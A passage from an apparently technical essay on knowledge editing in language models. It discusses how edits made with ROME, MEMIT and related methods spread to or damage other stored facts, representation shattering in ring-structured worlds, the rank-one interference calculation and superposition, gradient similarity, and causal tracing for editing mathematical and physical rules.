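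Their fine-tuning edits worked perfectly on the target and hardly affected other subjects. But when an edit should also have changed a second answer about the same subject, the model's agreement with the Bayesian answer to that second question fell from 97% to 1%. In one example, a woman's new place of study should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't make the inference. They tried only one editing method on one small model, and they accept that a larger model might do better. Vague questions don't explain the failure, though, because the questions in this world had exact answers.

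Another approach is to supply the missing context with the edit. Liu and colleagues replace the bare fact with a description of an event that brought it about, which indicates what else has changed. A model was more certain of its answers to related questions when the prompt contained the event than when it contained only the fact. For each edit, they also include a question that the event leaves open, to which the right answer is "I don't know". However, a language model wrote the events, so a person or a model still has to choose what to hold fixed.

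Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, go further and write several paragraphs describing a world in which the new fact is true. If the new fact is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the description can specify whether a year on Earth would still have the same length. They then train the model on 40,000 synthetic documents consistent with that description. After training on the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, a model can apply the claim in code for a smart oven or advice on kitchen safety. They also break the description into single-sentence edits and apply them with AlphaEdit, a more targeted method, but this often implants one aspect of the fact without producing a coherent whole.

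This reply also has limits. When challenged, the trained models maintained plausible falsehoods more reliably than claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it in physics problems, yet could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Slocum and colleagues also had to tag the synthetic documents and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages, because without these steps the model brought up the new fact in answer to unrelated questions. This resembles the interleaving that kept training on the penguin from disrupting what the network had learned about other animals. They measured how far a new fact spreads, how well it withstands challenge and how the model represents it, but did not directly count the neighbouring facts lost.

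A more radical reply is that a language model has no beliefs to keep consistent. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives two reasons why it is difficult to hold models to norms of coherence. Their training text is incoherent, and their output probabilities apply to words and don't measure the strength of a belief. Hase and colleagues consider a related view, on which a model is like a database and its inconsistencies are the fault of whoever maintains it. I don't think this solves the problem of scope, since a user who gets two incompatible answers is no better off. But it rightly places the responsibility on the editor, who has to write down any consequence they care about because the model can't be relied on to work it out.

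### Edits linked by a logical rule

Two edits can each be clear and still conflict. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, test two kinds of conflict. One is the reverse pair, in which the first edit changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and the second changes Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. Because both edits change whom Jacques is married to, the later one should take precedence, and the model should no longer give Jacques as Marie's husband.

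In a composite pair, a third fact links two edits. For example, the first edit changes the language of *Hamlet* from English to French, and the second changes the language Shakespeare wrote in from French to German. The third fact is that *Hamlet* is a notable work of Shakespeare's, so the model should now answer that *Hamlet* is in German.

Li and colleagues measure how far the second edit lowers the probability of the superseded answer. If p₁ is its probability after the first edit and p₂ its probability after the second, the measure is (p₁ − p₂)/p₁. At 100% the old answer has vanished, and at 0% the second edit has had no effect on it. They apply the same formula to the linking fact, which should lose nothing. For GPT-J the results were:

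| Method | Same question edited twice: old answer removed | Reverse pair: old answer removed | Composite pair: old answer removed | Composite pair: linking fact lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 99.9% | 97.2% | 89.0% | 90.0% |
| MEND | 82.4% | 60.7% | 64.0% | 43.0% |
| ROME | 94.3% | 0.1% | 39.3% | 81.0% |
| MEMIT | 88.9% | −1.2% | 28.8% | 64.5% |

ROME and MEMIT overwrite an earlier edit well when the new edit has the same subject and relation, but fail completely when it uses the inverse relation. Li and colleagues attribute this to both methods using the subject as the key. If the first edit is stored under Marie and the second under Jacques, the second doesn't change the outdated value stored under Marie. Anyone using either method would have to list the inverse of each fact and edit it separately.

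Fine-tuning removes the old answers best, but it also cuts the model's probability that Shakespeare's notable work is *Hamlet* by 90%. Losing that link is one logically acceptable way to resolve the conflict, because if Shakespeare didn't write *Hamlet*, the play can stay French while Shakespeare writes in German. Li and colleagues count the loss as damage because they had listed the authorship as a fact to keep. I doubt that training reached this solution through anything like reasoning, but we couldn't tell from a test of consistency alone.

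They also show that specifying more of the scope can help. In another experiment, they took questions with several correct answers, such as which awards a person had received, changed one answer to a wrong one, and then changed it back. The model should have ended up where it started. With MEMIT on GPT-J, however, 57% of the other correct answers had become less probable, or 72% when the wrong answer was unrelated in meaning to the right ones. When the edit request named several correct answers instead of one, those figures fell to 2.5% and 3.8%, but efficacy also fell, from over 99% to 94% and 80%.

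### The ring experiment

In these tests it can be hard to distinguish damage done by the edit from flaws in the model or disagreement about the right answer. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, avoided both problems by building a world of 2,048 numbered entities, arranged in three separate random circular orders. In each order, an entity has eight relations, to the neighbours one, two, three and four steps away in either direction, making 24 relations in all. These relations entail one another. For example, if entity 7 is one step clockwise from entity 3, then 3 is one step anticlockwise from 7, and the entity one step clockwise from 7 is two steps clockwise from 3.

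They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through this world, written as alternating entities and relations. For many inverse pairs of facts, they left one of the two out of the training text to see whether the model would infer it. The model recalled 98.3%, 93.7% and 99.4% of the training facts in the three orders, and its accuracy on the missing inverses was almost the same. On chains of two relations that it hadn't seen together, it scored between 79% and 94%. The network's vectors for the entities formed a ring that matched the circular order.

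Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to correct single facts that the model had learned wrongly. A correction brings the model closer to the true arrangement, so no right answer should be lost. But recall fell by about 22 percentage points on average, and by the same amount in the two orders unrelated to the edit.

They also made false edits, sorted by the number of steps along the circle between the old answer and the new one. The next table gives the average change in recall, in percentage points, for an order that the editor neither edited nor used as protected examples. The correct change is zero in every case.

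| Method | Correcting a wrong fact | False edit, distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −21.8 | −1.8 | −67.0 | −77.9 |
| MEMIT | −6.5 | −1.2 | −51.9 | −70.3 |
| AlphaEdit | −3.8 | −0.9 | −47.5 | −66.1 |
| PMET | −2.0 | −1.0 | −43.4 | −52.7 |

The three later methods do less harm than ROME, especially for corrections, but none of them handles a false edit of two steps or more. Most of the damage appears between distance 1 and distance 2, and then it levels off.

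In the edited order, a false edit raises the belief-revision problem again, since the circle can accommodate it in more than one way. But simply swapping the old and new answers in the circle would usually make the edited fact true and keep everything else consistent. Each of the two entities is the subject of eight facts in that order and the object of eight more, so a swap changes at most 32 of 16,384 facts, or 0.2%. With ROME, recall in the edited order fell by 77.9 points at distance 4, which is too large a loss for any interpretation of the edit's consequences to explain.

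A true correction with ROME also did more harm than a false edit at distance 1. The harm seems to depend on how far the new answer is from the model's current one, not on whether the new answer is true. Some of the model's wrong answers were presumably far from the correct ones on the circle.

### Representation shattering

Nishi and colleagues attribute the damage to the ring of vectors inside the network, which the edit distorts in order to fit the new fact. They call this representation shattering. To measure it, they calculate the distance between every pair of entity vectors before the edit and put the results in a matrix D₀. After the edit they do the same to get D₁. The distortion is

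R = ‖D₁ − D₀‖ / ‖D₀‖

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. If no distance changes, R is 0. Rotating or shifting the whole ring also leaves R at 0, but exchanging two entities does not. R isn't purely a measure of shape, because a ring that doubled in size and stayed perfectly round would have an R of 1.

For false edits with ROME, R was about 15 times as large at distance 4 as at distance 1. Among the corrective edits, those with a larger R also lost more accuracy, and a straight-line relationship with R accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy (r² = 0.905). Plots of the vectors showed the same pattern, with the ring intact in an edited model that had kept its accuracy and unrecognisable in one that had lost most of it.

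This is strong evidence that distortion and damage go together, but weaker evidence that one causes the other. Nishi and colleagues argue that choosing the edit distance is a rough way to intervene on the geometry, though they don't claim this proves causation. A longer-distance edit may also need a larger change to the weights, which could distort the vectors and separately make the answers worse. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses a different measure of distortion, treats a high value as a sign of structural risk that need not lead to wrong answers. It found that larger distortions generally went with worse efficacy, locality and portability for several methods. Editing methods have started to use the idea despite the uncertainty about cause. *ManiEdit* (2026) defines an edit as moving one small part of the arrangement of vectors,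 and tries to preserve the geometry of the rest.

Circles like this also occur in real language models, where the vectors for the months of the year form a ring. Nishi and colleagues edited Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers to prompts such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of". They changed the correct answer, September, to August, July or June, which are 1, 2 and 3 months away from it. They made 36 edits at each distance, covering all twelve starting months and gaps of eight, nine and ten months, and applied them with MEMIT in batches of four. As the distance grew, the ring became more distorted and the model's score on MMLU-Redux, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, gradually declined.

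This test is more relevant to rule editing than most, because the 36 edits at distance 1 amount to a new rule in which "eight months later" means seven, nine means eight, and ten means nine. The other gaps keep their old rule, so seven months and eight months after January are now both August, which is impossible if the twelve months form a circle. The ring also broke up in Mamba 2.8B, a language model with a different architecture. The effect was much weaker for cities and countries in GPT-2 XL. Moving a city to the country farthest away in the model's own arrangement distorted the vectors only about 15% more, on average, than moving it to the nearest.

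The two-layer model can show that an editing method destroys correct answers even when the edit is true, the rest of the scope is beyond dispute and the model had learned the material well, but it can't show how much harm a single edit does in a large model. Nishi and colleagues used dozens of edits on Llama because, in earlier work on real language models, the harm had been easiest to detect after many edits, so a loss of 22 points from one correction is clearly not typical. They suggest distrusting any method that fails on such a simple task, but only the relations are simple. The model has to fit 2,048 entities into vectors of only 24 numbers, so most of those vectors must overlap with many others, and how much an edit to one of them moves the rest depends on that overlap.

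## Calculating how far one weight edit moves the other stored items

For a single weight matrix, anyone who has the keys can calculate exactly how far a change made for one item moves the value of each of the others, because the matrix multiplies every key by the same numbers. ROME, MEMIT and several later editing methods are built on this calculation. Nobody can work out on paper what an edit will do to a whole language model.

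### The smallest change that stores the new value

Let W be the weight matrix, K the matrix whose columns are the stored keys, and V the matrix whose corresponding columns are the values those keys should return. Assume that W already minimizes the total squared error ‖WK − V‖².

An editor wants the key kᵢ to return a new value v*. The value has to change by r = v* − Wkᵢ, which papers call the residual. If Δ is the change to the matrix, the edit must satisfy Δkᵢ = r. Countless matrices do, so Meng and colleagues pick the one that leaves the smallest error on the stored pairs. Because W was already the best fit, the error after the edit splits neatly:

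‖(W + Δ)K − V‖² = ‖WK − V‖² + ‖ΔK‖²

The edit can't affect the first term. The second is the total squared distance by which the edit moves the stored values, so the editor has to minimise it.

Let C = KKᵀ, a square matrix that records how the stored keys are spread over the available directions. If δ is one row of Δ, written as a column, its share of the disturbance is δᵀCδ. It also has to satisfy δᵀkᵢ = ρ, where ρ is the matching entry of r. Setting the derivative of δᵀCδ − 2λ(δᵀkᵢ − ρ) to zero gives Cδ = λkᵢ, so δ = λC⁻¹kᵢ. The constraint then fixes λ at ρ / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ). Stacking the rows gives the whole edit:

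Δ = r (C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀ / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ)

Every row of Δ is a multiple of the same vector, C⁻¹kᵢ. A matrix like this has rank one, hence the name rank-one edit. To find out what the edit does to another item, multiply Δ by that item's key:

Δkⱼ = p(i,j) r, where p(i,j) = (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ) / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ)

The number p(i,j) is the interference coefficient. If it is 1, item j moves as far as the edited item. If it is 0, item j doesn't move, and if it is negative, item j moves in the opposite direction. The coefficient depends only on the keys, so an editor can calculate it before choosing the new value. The movement also depends on r, so a bigger change to the edited item moves the other items proportionally further.

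### Three keys in two dimensions

Suppose a matrix stores three items with the keys (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), and we edit the first. The second key partly overlaps the first, and the third is at right angles to it.

The simplest choice is to replace C with the identity matrix, which ignores how the keys are spread. The coefficient is then the dot product of the two keys divided by the squared length of the edited item's key. The second item moves by 0.6 of the change, and the third doesn't move.

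The true C is the sum of kkᵀ over the three keys:

C = [1.36, 0.48; 0.48, 1.64] and C⁻¹ = [0.82, −0.24; −0.24, 0.68]

C⁻¹k₁ is (0.82, −0.24), and k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁ is 0.82. The coefficient is (0.6 × 0.82 − 0.8 × 0.24) / 0.82, or about 0.37, for the second item and −0.24 / 0.82, or about −0.29, for the third.

| C calculated from | Second item moves by | Third item moves by | Total squared disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
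| Nothing (identity matrix) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |
| All three keys | 0.37 | −0.29 | 0.22 |
| The first two keys only | 0 | −0.75 | 0.56 |

Using the true C instead of the identity matrix reduces the total disturbance from 0.36 to 0.22, but it moves the third item, which the identity matrix left unchanged. This is better if all items matter equally. If the third item were modus tollens and the second a piece of trivia, the identity matrix would be the better choice.

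The last row of the table covers two situations. If the matrix stores only the first two items, the edit doesn't move the other one. But C protects only the keys used to calculate it. If the matrix also stores the third item and the editor left it out of C, that item moves by three quarters of the change, and the total disturbance is worse than with no C.

Interference is also asymmetrical. Editing the second item moves the first by 0.6 and the third by 0.8, for a total squared disturbance of 1.00. The true C doesn't help here because the second key lies midway between the other two, so moving away from one would mean moving towards the other.

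### Why some interference is unavoidable

Write hᵢ for kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ, the denominator of the coefficient. Substituting the best edit into ‖ΔK‖² gives a total movement of ‖r‖²/hᵢ. The edited item itself accounts for ‖r‖² of this, which leaves

spill from editing item i = 1/hᵢ − 1

in units of ‖r‖². For the first item in the example, 1/0.82 − 1 is 0.22, as in the table. There is no spill only if hᵢ is 1, which is also the highest value it can have.

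The values of hᵢ for all the stored items add up to the number of dimensions, d, because their sum is the trace of C⁻¹C, the d-by-d identity matrix. In the example they are 0.82, 0.50 and 0.68, which add up to 2. With n items, the average is d/n. If n is greater than d, the average is below 1, so at least one item has an hᵢ below 1, and editing that item moves others. An individual item can still be edited without moving the others if its key has a direction to itself.

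Storing more items than there are dimensions is called superposition. By the same argument, when n items are stored in d dimensions, the spill is at least n/d − 1, averaged over which item the editor picks. For a matrix that stores 100,000 items with keys of 4,096 numbers, the average spill is at least 23 times the squared size of the edit itself. If that minimum were spread evenly over the other items, each would move by only about 1.5% of the size of the edit, so the edit could look harmless in any test of a few hundred questions. In practice the spread is unlikely to be even, and the items with keys closest to the edited item's key take most of the damage.

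### From image generators to language models

The idea of treating a matrix as a memory for pairs of keys and values goes back to work by Kohonen and Anderson in 1972. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) used it in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* to edit networks that generate images. They reasonably described their edits as changes to the network's rules, since one edit affects every image the network will produce. For example, of 1,000 generated pictures of churches, 64 had a visible watermark in the middle and 26 at the bottom, copied from stock photographs in the training data. After a rank-one edit to one layer, none did. Switching off the 60 neurons most associated with the watermarks left four watermarks and distorted the churches.

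Another edit, which replaced domes with spires, changed 92% of the dome pixels. Fine-tuning all the weights changed 41% and altered the rest of the picture far more. The most rule-like edit was to a model that generated kitchen scenes and had learned to draw reflections on shiny tables when a scene had bright windows. Bau and colleagues reversed this rule, so that adding windows dimmed the reflections. They found the direction for that edit by optimisation, using 15 pairs of scenes, instead of taking it from one key.

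Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, applied the method to networks that recognise images. One classifier often failed to identify vehicles on snowy roads. They pasted snow texture over the road in a single picture of a police van, then edited one layer so that the key for the snowy road returned the value for an ordinary road. The classifier then made fewer errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, while fine-tuning on the same picture didn't help.

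Snow helps the network recognise some things, such as skis, so the edit could easily have done harm. On 246 other test images containing snow, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three images. In a larger set of artificial tests, edits made with only three example images from one class often cut errors on other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning usually caused more errors on those classes than it fixed. In these tests Santurkar and colleagues considered only settings that lowered overall accuracy by at most 0.25%, so the results exclude the most damaging uses of either method.

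In 2022, ROME applied the rank-one edit to facts in language models. The edit needs a key, a value and C. The key comes from the last token of the subject's name, averaged over several short random texts placed before the name. An optimiser finds the value by searching for a vector that makes the model give the new object, with a penalty if the model's description of what the subject is changes too much. Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 keys, taken from every kind of token in a sample of Wikipedia articles. The edit takes about two seconds on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights.

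They tested it on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts they built for the purpose. Efficacy and generality count how often the edited model finds the new object more probable than the old one. Locality counts how often it still prefers the old object for similar subjects that really have it, such as other sights in Paris after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

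| Method | Efficacy | Generality (rewordings) | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME loses fewer than three points of locality, even though the test deliberately uses subjects likely to have similar keys. But ROME can still distort the edited subject in ways these scores don't measure. After an edit changed the model's stored developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, the model wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

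Meng and colleagues note that they did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, which leaves a gap for anyone editing rules. The image edits could change a rule through one key because the same key matched snow, or domes, in many different pictures. Cases of an inference pattern may not share a key in this way. The Wikipedia sample is also a problem, because a pattern such as modus tollens probably accounts for very few of its tokens. C would then give the pattern little protection, as with the third item in the last row of the earlier table.

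### The same overlap makes an edit general

A reworded question that produces a slightly different key gets the new answer only because its coefficient is close to 1. *TANSAR* (2026), which studies memories of this kind, attributes both generalisation to paraphrases and crosstalk between items to correlation between keys. An editor wants coefficients near 1 for other cases of the edited rule and near 0 for everything else.

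These aims can conflict. In the two-item example, suppose a rewording of the first item has the key (1, 0.1). Its coefficient is 1 with the identity matrix but falls to 0.925 with the C that fully protects the second item. It falls because the edit now has no effect along the second key's direction, and the rewording is slightly closer to that direction than the first key is.

In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger version of this in Qwen2.5-7B. They edited several facts about one subject together and measured how far a change of phrasing, such as turning the statement into an instruction, shifted the edit's contribution to the output. With the usual C, the shift averaged 26.1, but the new answers held only up to a shift of about 23.3. Replacing C with the identity matrix reduced the average shift to 17.4. They also argue that C is unnecessary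 because the keys of different subjects are almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.04.

I am wary of applying that conclusion to rules. An average of 0.04 is a poor guide to the few closest items, which are the ones an editor usually worries about. The edits in question were also unusually fragile. An edit of one isolated fact tolerated a shift of about 92.9, so a shift of 26 would not have broken it.

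Translations are a harder test than rewordings. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, edited facts in English in Llama-3.1-8B and calculated the same coefficient for the matching keys in other languages. It peaked at about 0.4 for German but stayed below 0.08 in every layer for Hindi and Urdu. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model preferred the new answer in 97% of cases in English, 90% in German, 59% in Hindi and 54% in Urdu.

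A high coefficient p(i,j) isn't enough to update a related item correctly, because a rank-one edit moves every item along the same direction, r. If another item should change by r′, the edit moves it by p(i,j) r and leaves a gap of r′ − p(i,j) r. No coefficient can close the part of that gap perpendicular to r, and Verma and colleagues found that this part was the main obstacle to transfer between languages. The same is presumably true of entailed relations. An edit that places the Space Needle in London should also place it in the United Kingdom, but the second change may require a different direction from the first.

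The direction of the residual offers a second way to limit conflict between edits. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) proves that if two edits have residuals at right angles, their changes to the weight matrix are at right angles too, whatever their keys. The first edit still moves the second item's value by p(i,j) r, but in a direction that the second edit doesn't use. This movement may or may not matter to the layers that follow.

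At the other extreme, two items can have the same key. ROME and MEMIT take the key from the subject, so Apple's chief executive and Apple's headquarters get nearly the same one. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) reports that two such keys in GPT-J have a cosine close to 1, and that a second edit to the same subject often undoes the first. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) calls this a key collision. A matrix can return only one value for one key, so no choice of C will separate the two items. The same could happen with the aneurysm error if an editor reads the key at a point where the network represents the faulty inference and modus tollens almost identically. Any change to the first would then carry over to the second.

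### Overlap in real language models

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, extended the calculation from one edit to many. Each edit adds its own rank-one matrix, so after n edits the value of an untouched item j has moved by

p(1,j) r₁ + p(2,j) r₂ + … + p(n,j) rₙ

where each residual is measured from the matrix as it stood just before that edit. The same sum applies to facts that the editor has already changed, except that it includes only the later edits. The first edit is therefore exposed to interference from all the others, and the last to none.

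They then measured the coefficients in eleven models: three sizes of GPT-2, three of Pythia, two of Llama 2, plus GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They chose 128 facts that every model could complete correctly, took the keys at the last token of each subject, and calculated the coefficient for every pair in every layer. Every layer of every model had non-zero coefficients. Most were very close to zero, but a few were large.

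Overlap was lower in larger models. In the first layer, the twentieth-highest coefficient was 0.61 in GPT-2 Small, 0.53 in GPT-2 Medium, 0.35 in GPT-2 Large and 0.07 in the much larger GPT-J. This roughly fits the earlier argument, since larger models have longer keys and so more dimensions to share out. Hu and colleagues summarise the trend with kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and a few extreme values. Kurtosis tended to rise with model size in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families. It was higher in early layers than in late ones, and lower in Llama 2 than in smaller models from the other two families.

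Kurtosis is an awkward measure for an editor, though, because a few extreme overlaps also raise it. In GPT-J's first layer, seven pairs of facts have a coefficient of 1.00, and no other pair exceeds 0.13. One of the seven pairs is the native languages of Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, and another is the developers of Mac OS X 10.1 and Windows 8.1. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model treats closely related knowledge the same way, and infer that changing Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's.

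A simpler explanation is that the two subjects in all seven pairs end in the same letters or digits ("ovsky", ".1"), and the key comes from the last token. Meng and colleagues mention that GPT-J runs attention and the feed-forward block side by side, so in the first layer the feed-forward block has not yet received anything from earlier tokens. Two names that end in the same token must therefore have identical keys in that layer, even if the subjects are unrelated. These pairs would probably be much easier to tell apart in a middle layer, where ROME makes its edits.

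### Is superposition the fundamental cause?

Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason editing fails after many edits. They are partly right, because within one linear layer a rank-one edit moves exactly those other items whose coefficients aren't zero, and with more items than dimensions, some coefficients can't be zero. The calculation is also exact inside a real model, since the keys come from earlier layers, which the edit doesn't change.

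But the calculation stops at the output of that layer. The moved value then passes through all the later layers, which are not linear and may absorb a small shift or amplify it. For example, the snow edit presumably moved the values for snow in many of the 246 other images, but the network lost only three correct answers.

The argument about accumulation is also less rigorous than the algebra behind it. Hu and colleagues write that interference grows linearly with the number of edits and eventually tends to infinity, but their own measurements show positive and negative coefficients centred on zero. If the terms in the sum were independent, they would partly cancel, and the total would grow with the square root of the number of edits. A hundred edits would then do ten times the damage of one. The damage would get closer to a hundred times only if something aligned the residuals.

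Even GPT-2 Small has keys with 3,072 numbers, enough to store 128 facts without interference among them, so overlap among 128 facts doesn't show that the model has run out of dimensions. The coefficients are nonzero because C comes from Wikipedia text in general, and the edit is a compromise between these facts and everything else in the sample.

Their direct test used ROME to edit GPT-J repeatedly while recording its confidence in unrelated facts, which declined until the model forgot them. Their account predicts this, but they didn't vary the amount of overlap, so the result also fits other explanations. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) attributes this kind of decline to damage to the directions in which the weight matrix has its strongest effects. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which tests models that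 fill in text in several passes, found that about 99% of edits were still in place after 100 ROME edits in a row. Generality and locality dropped most in the first ten edits and then levelled off or partly recovered, which doesn't look like steadily accumulating damage.

Within the edited layer, an edit can therefore interfere with another stored item only if their keys overlap, and overlap is a good reason to expect some interference. These experiments don't settle whether overlap is what eventually ruins a heavily edited model.

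### The general version, for any network

The rank-one formula covers one matrix and one kind of edit. For small steps of ordinary training, a similar calculation works for a network of any design. Let Lᵢ be the loss on item i, meaning the error that training tries to reduce, and let ∇Lᵢ be its gradient, the list of how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. One training step of size η on item i subtracts η∇Lᵢ from the weights. To first order, the loss on item j becomes

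new Lⱼ ≈ old Lⱼ − η (∇Lᵢ · ∇Lⱼ)

Training on item i also improves item j if their gradients have a positive dot product, makes it worse if the dot product is negative, and leaves it unchanged if the gradients are at right angles.

For a single weight matrix, the gradient for item i is gᵢkᵢᵀ, where gᵢ is the gradient with respect to the value that the matrix returns. The dot product then splits into two factors:

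∇Lᵢ · ∇Lⱼ = (gᵢ · gⱼ)(kᵢ · kⱼ)

The first factor compares the changes that the two items need in their outputs. The second is the overlap between their keys, as in the rank-one edit with C set to the identity. These factors explain why training on the penguin harmed the answers for the robin but not those for the fish. The key overlap was positive for both, because the network had similar patterns for all the animals. The output factor was negative for the robin, which needed to keep "fly", and positive for the fish, which needed the same outputs as the penguin.

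The approximation can understate how much an edit damages items the network has learned well. Such an item has almost no error and therefore almost no gradient, so the formula shows hardly any damage from the first step. The damage builds up over later steps, as the item's error and gradient grow.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, turned the idea into a measure called GradSim. For two facts, it takes the gradient of the model's probability for each original answer and computes the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which depends only on their directions. They compared GradSim with the results of ROME and MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2 7B, using the six categories of questions from Cohen and colleagues.

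For entailed relations, the edited model's probability for the correct new answer tended to rise more when GradSim was higher, with a correlation of up to 0.85. The data also formed two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits, and some of the correlation may come from the difference between the clusters. They note that they haven't shown that similar gradients cause an edit to spread.

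They found no significant correlation for relations that should have stayed the same, and they present this as confirmation that the measure is specific to changes that ought to happen. The result is disappointing for an editor who wants to predict damage. It is also slightly surprising, because the first-order formula applies equally to wanted and unwanted changes. The correlation may be missing because a cosine leaves out the lengths of the gradients, which affect how much each answer moves. The hidden-state comparison by Baser and colleagues looks more useful for predicting damage.

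GradSim did help explain some errors. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the plain and negated statements were very similar, and the probabilities of the two answers rose almost in proportion. The edited models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language DiCaprio speaks. The gradient for the edited fact was closer to the gradient for that answer than to the gradient for "Arabic". The negation result is a bad sign for the aneurysm correction, which depends on the network treating "bleeding" and "no bleeding" differently.

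## Finding the layers that carry a rule

The interference coefficient describes one weight matrix, but a language model has a feed-forward block in every layer (GPT-J has 28 layers), so an editor also has to decide which layers to change. ROME and MEMIT use causal tracing to choose them, a method Meng and colleagues introduced with ROME. In 2026 Wang and colleagues applied causal tracing to rules of mathematics and physics and designed an editing method based on the results. Their edits carried over to different forms of a rule much better than earlier ones did, but it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from finding the right layers.

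### Causal tracing

Tracing runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as usual. The experimenter records its internal states and the probability it gives to the right answer, "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the input vectors for the subject, the Space Needle. The model loses information about what the prompt refers to, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
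3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but at one token and one layer the experimenter puts back the state from the clean run. The remaining layers then compute as usual.

If the probability recovers, the restored state contained information that the answer depends on. Let x be the prompt, x̃ the prompt with noise, y the right answer and hₗ the state at layer l. The probability in the third run is p(y | x̃; hₗ ← clean hₗ), and the effect of restoring layer l is

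rₗ = p(y | x̃; hₗ ← clean hₗ) − p(y | x̃)

Dividing rₗ by the whole loss, p(y | x) − p(y | x̃), gives the fraction of the loss that the restored state recovers.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring the output of a single feed-forward block made almost no difference, so they restored ten neighbouring blocks at a time. This worked best at the last token of the subject's name, with the ten blocks centred on layer 17. The probability rose to 15.0%, recovering 6.5 of the 18.5 percentage points lost, or about 35%.

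A window of ten layers in a 48-layer model can indicate a region but not a single layer. Methods that trace circuits instead of layers aim to be more precise. The peak can also move with the prompt's wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12, 16 or 20 for different wordings. The decisive token is not always the last one in the name. When GPT-2 XL retrieves the developer of Windows Media Player, the important token is "Windows".

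### One rule in three forms

Wang and colleagues extended RuleEdit, a benchmark of 80 rules that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2026, to 200 rules using Wikipedia's mathematics pages and an introductory physics textbook. (Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2025) present a different benchmark with the same name.) Each rule has a formula, a description and a numerical instance, for 600 items in all. The language model Gemini wrote false versions of the rules to serve as edits, and one annotator checked them. For example, the law of refraction, n₁ sin θ₁ = n₂ sin θ₂, becomes n₁ − sin θ₁ = n₂ − sin θ₂.

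They left out rules that are very long, heavily conditional or dependent on specialised assumptions, so the results may not apply to, for example, a legal provision with several exceptions.

For tracing, they used the true rules. The three prompts for the geometric mean ask for its formula, for a description, and for the geometric mean of 3, 9 and 27, which is 9. In each case the noise goes on the tokens of the rule's name. In all four models they tested, restoration had the strongest effect at the last token of that name, but the best layers depended on the form:

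| Model | Formulas and descriptions | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | Layers 2–4 | Layers 13–15 |
| Qwen2-7B | Around layers 3–5 | Around layers 12–14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Around layers 3–5 | Around layers 12–14 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Around layers 7–9 | Around layers 15–16 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a model organises the forms of one rule in different places, with concepts and symbols in early layers and calculation in the middle. The pattern is consistent across models, but the measurement doesn't fully support the conclusion. In the instance prompt, the numbers 3, 9 and 27 come after the words "geometric mean". These models draw only on earlier tokens, so the state at the end of the name can't contain the numbers or the answer. It can only help the model determine which operation to perform. The middle-layer peak may therefore show when the model uses that information in a calculation,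 not that it stores instances separately from the formula.

The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the 1,000 tracing prompts for each form are 200 different prompts, each copied five times. Meng and colleagues traced only facts that the model could already complete, but Wang and colleagues don't describe selecting prompts this way. If a model can't apply a rule, there is little correct behaviour to trace. For example, when GPT-J was asked for the geometric mean of 12 and 13 before editing, it multiplied them and answered 156.

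### Editing two groups of layers

Their method, Distributed Multi-Layer Editing (DMLE), makes two updates for each rule, both based on MEMIT. One update covers the formula and the description together and goes into the early layers. It looks for the matrix Ŵ that minimises

Σ‖Ŵk_f − v_f‖² + Σ‖Ŵk_d − v_d‖²

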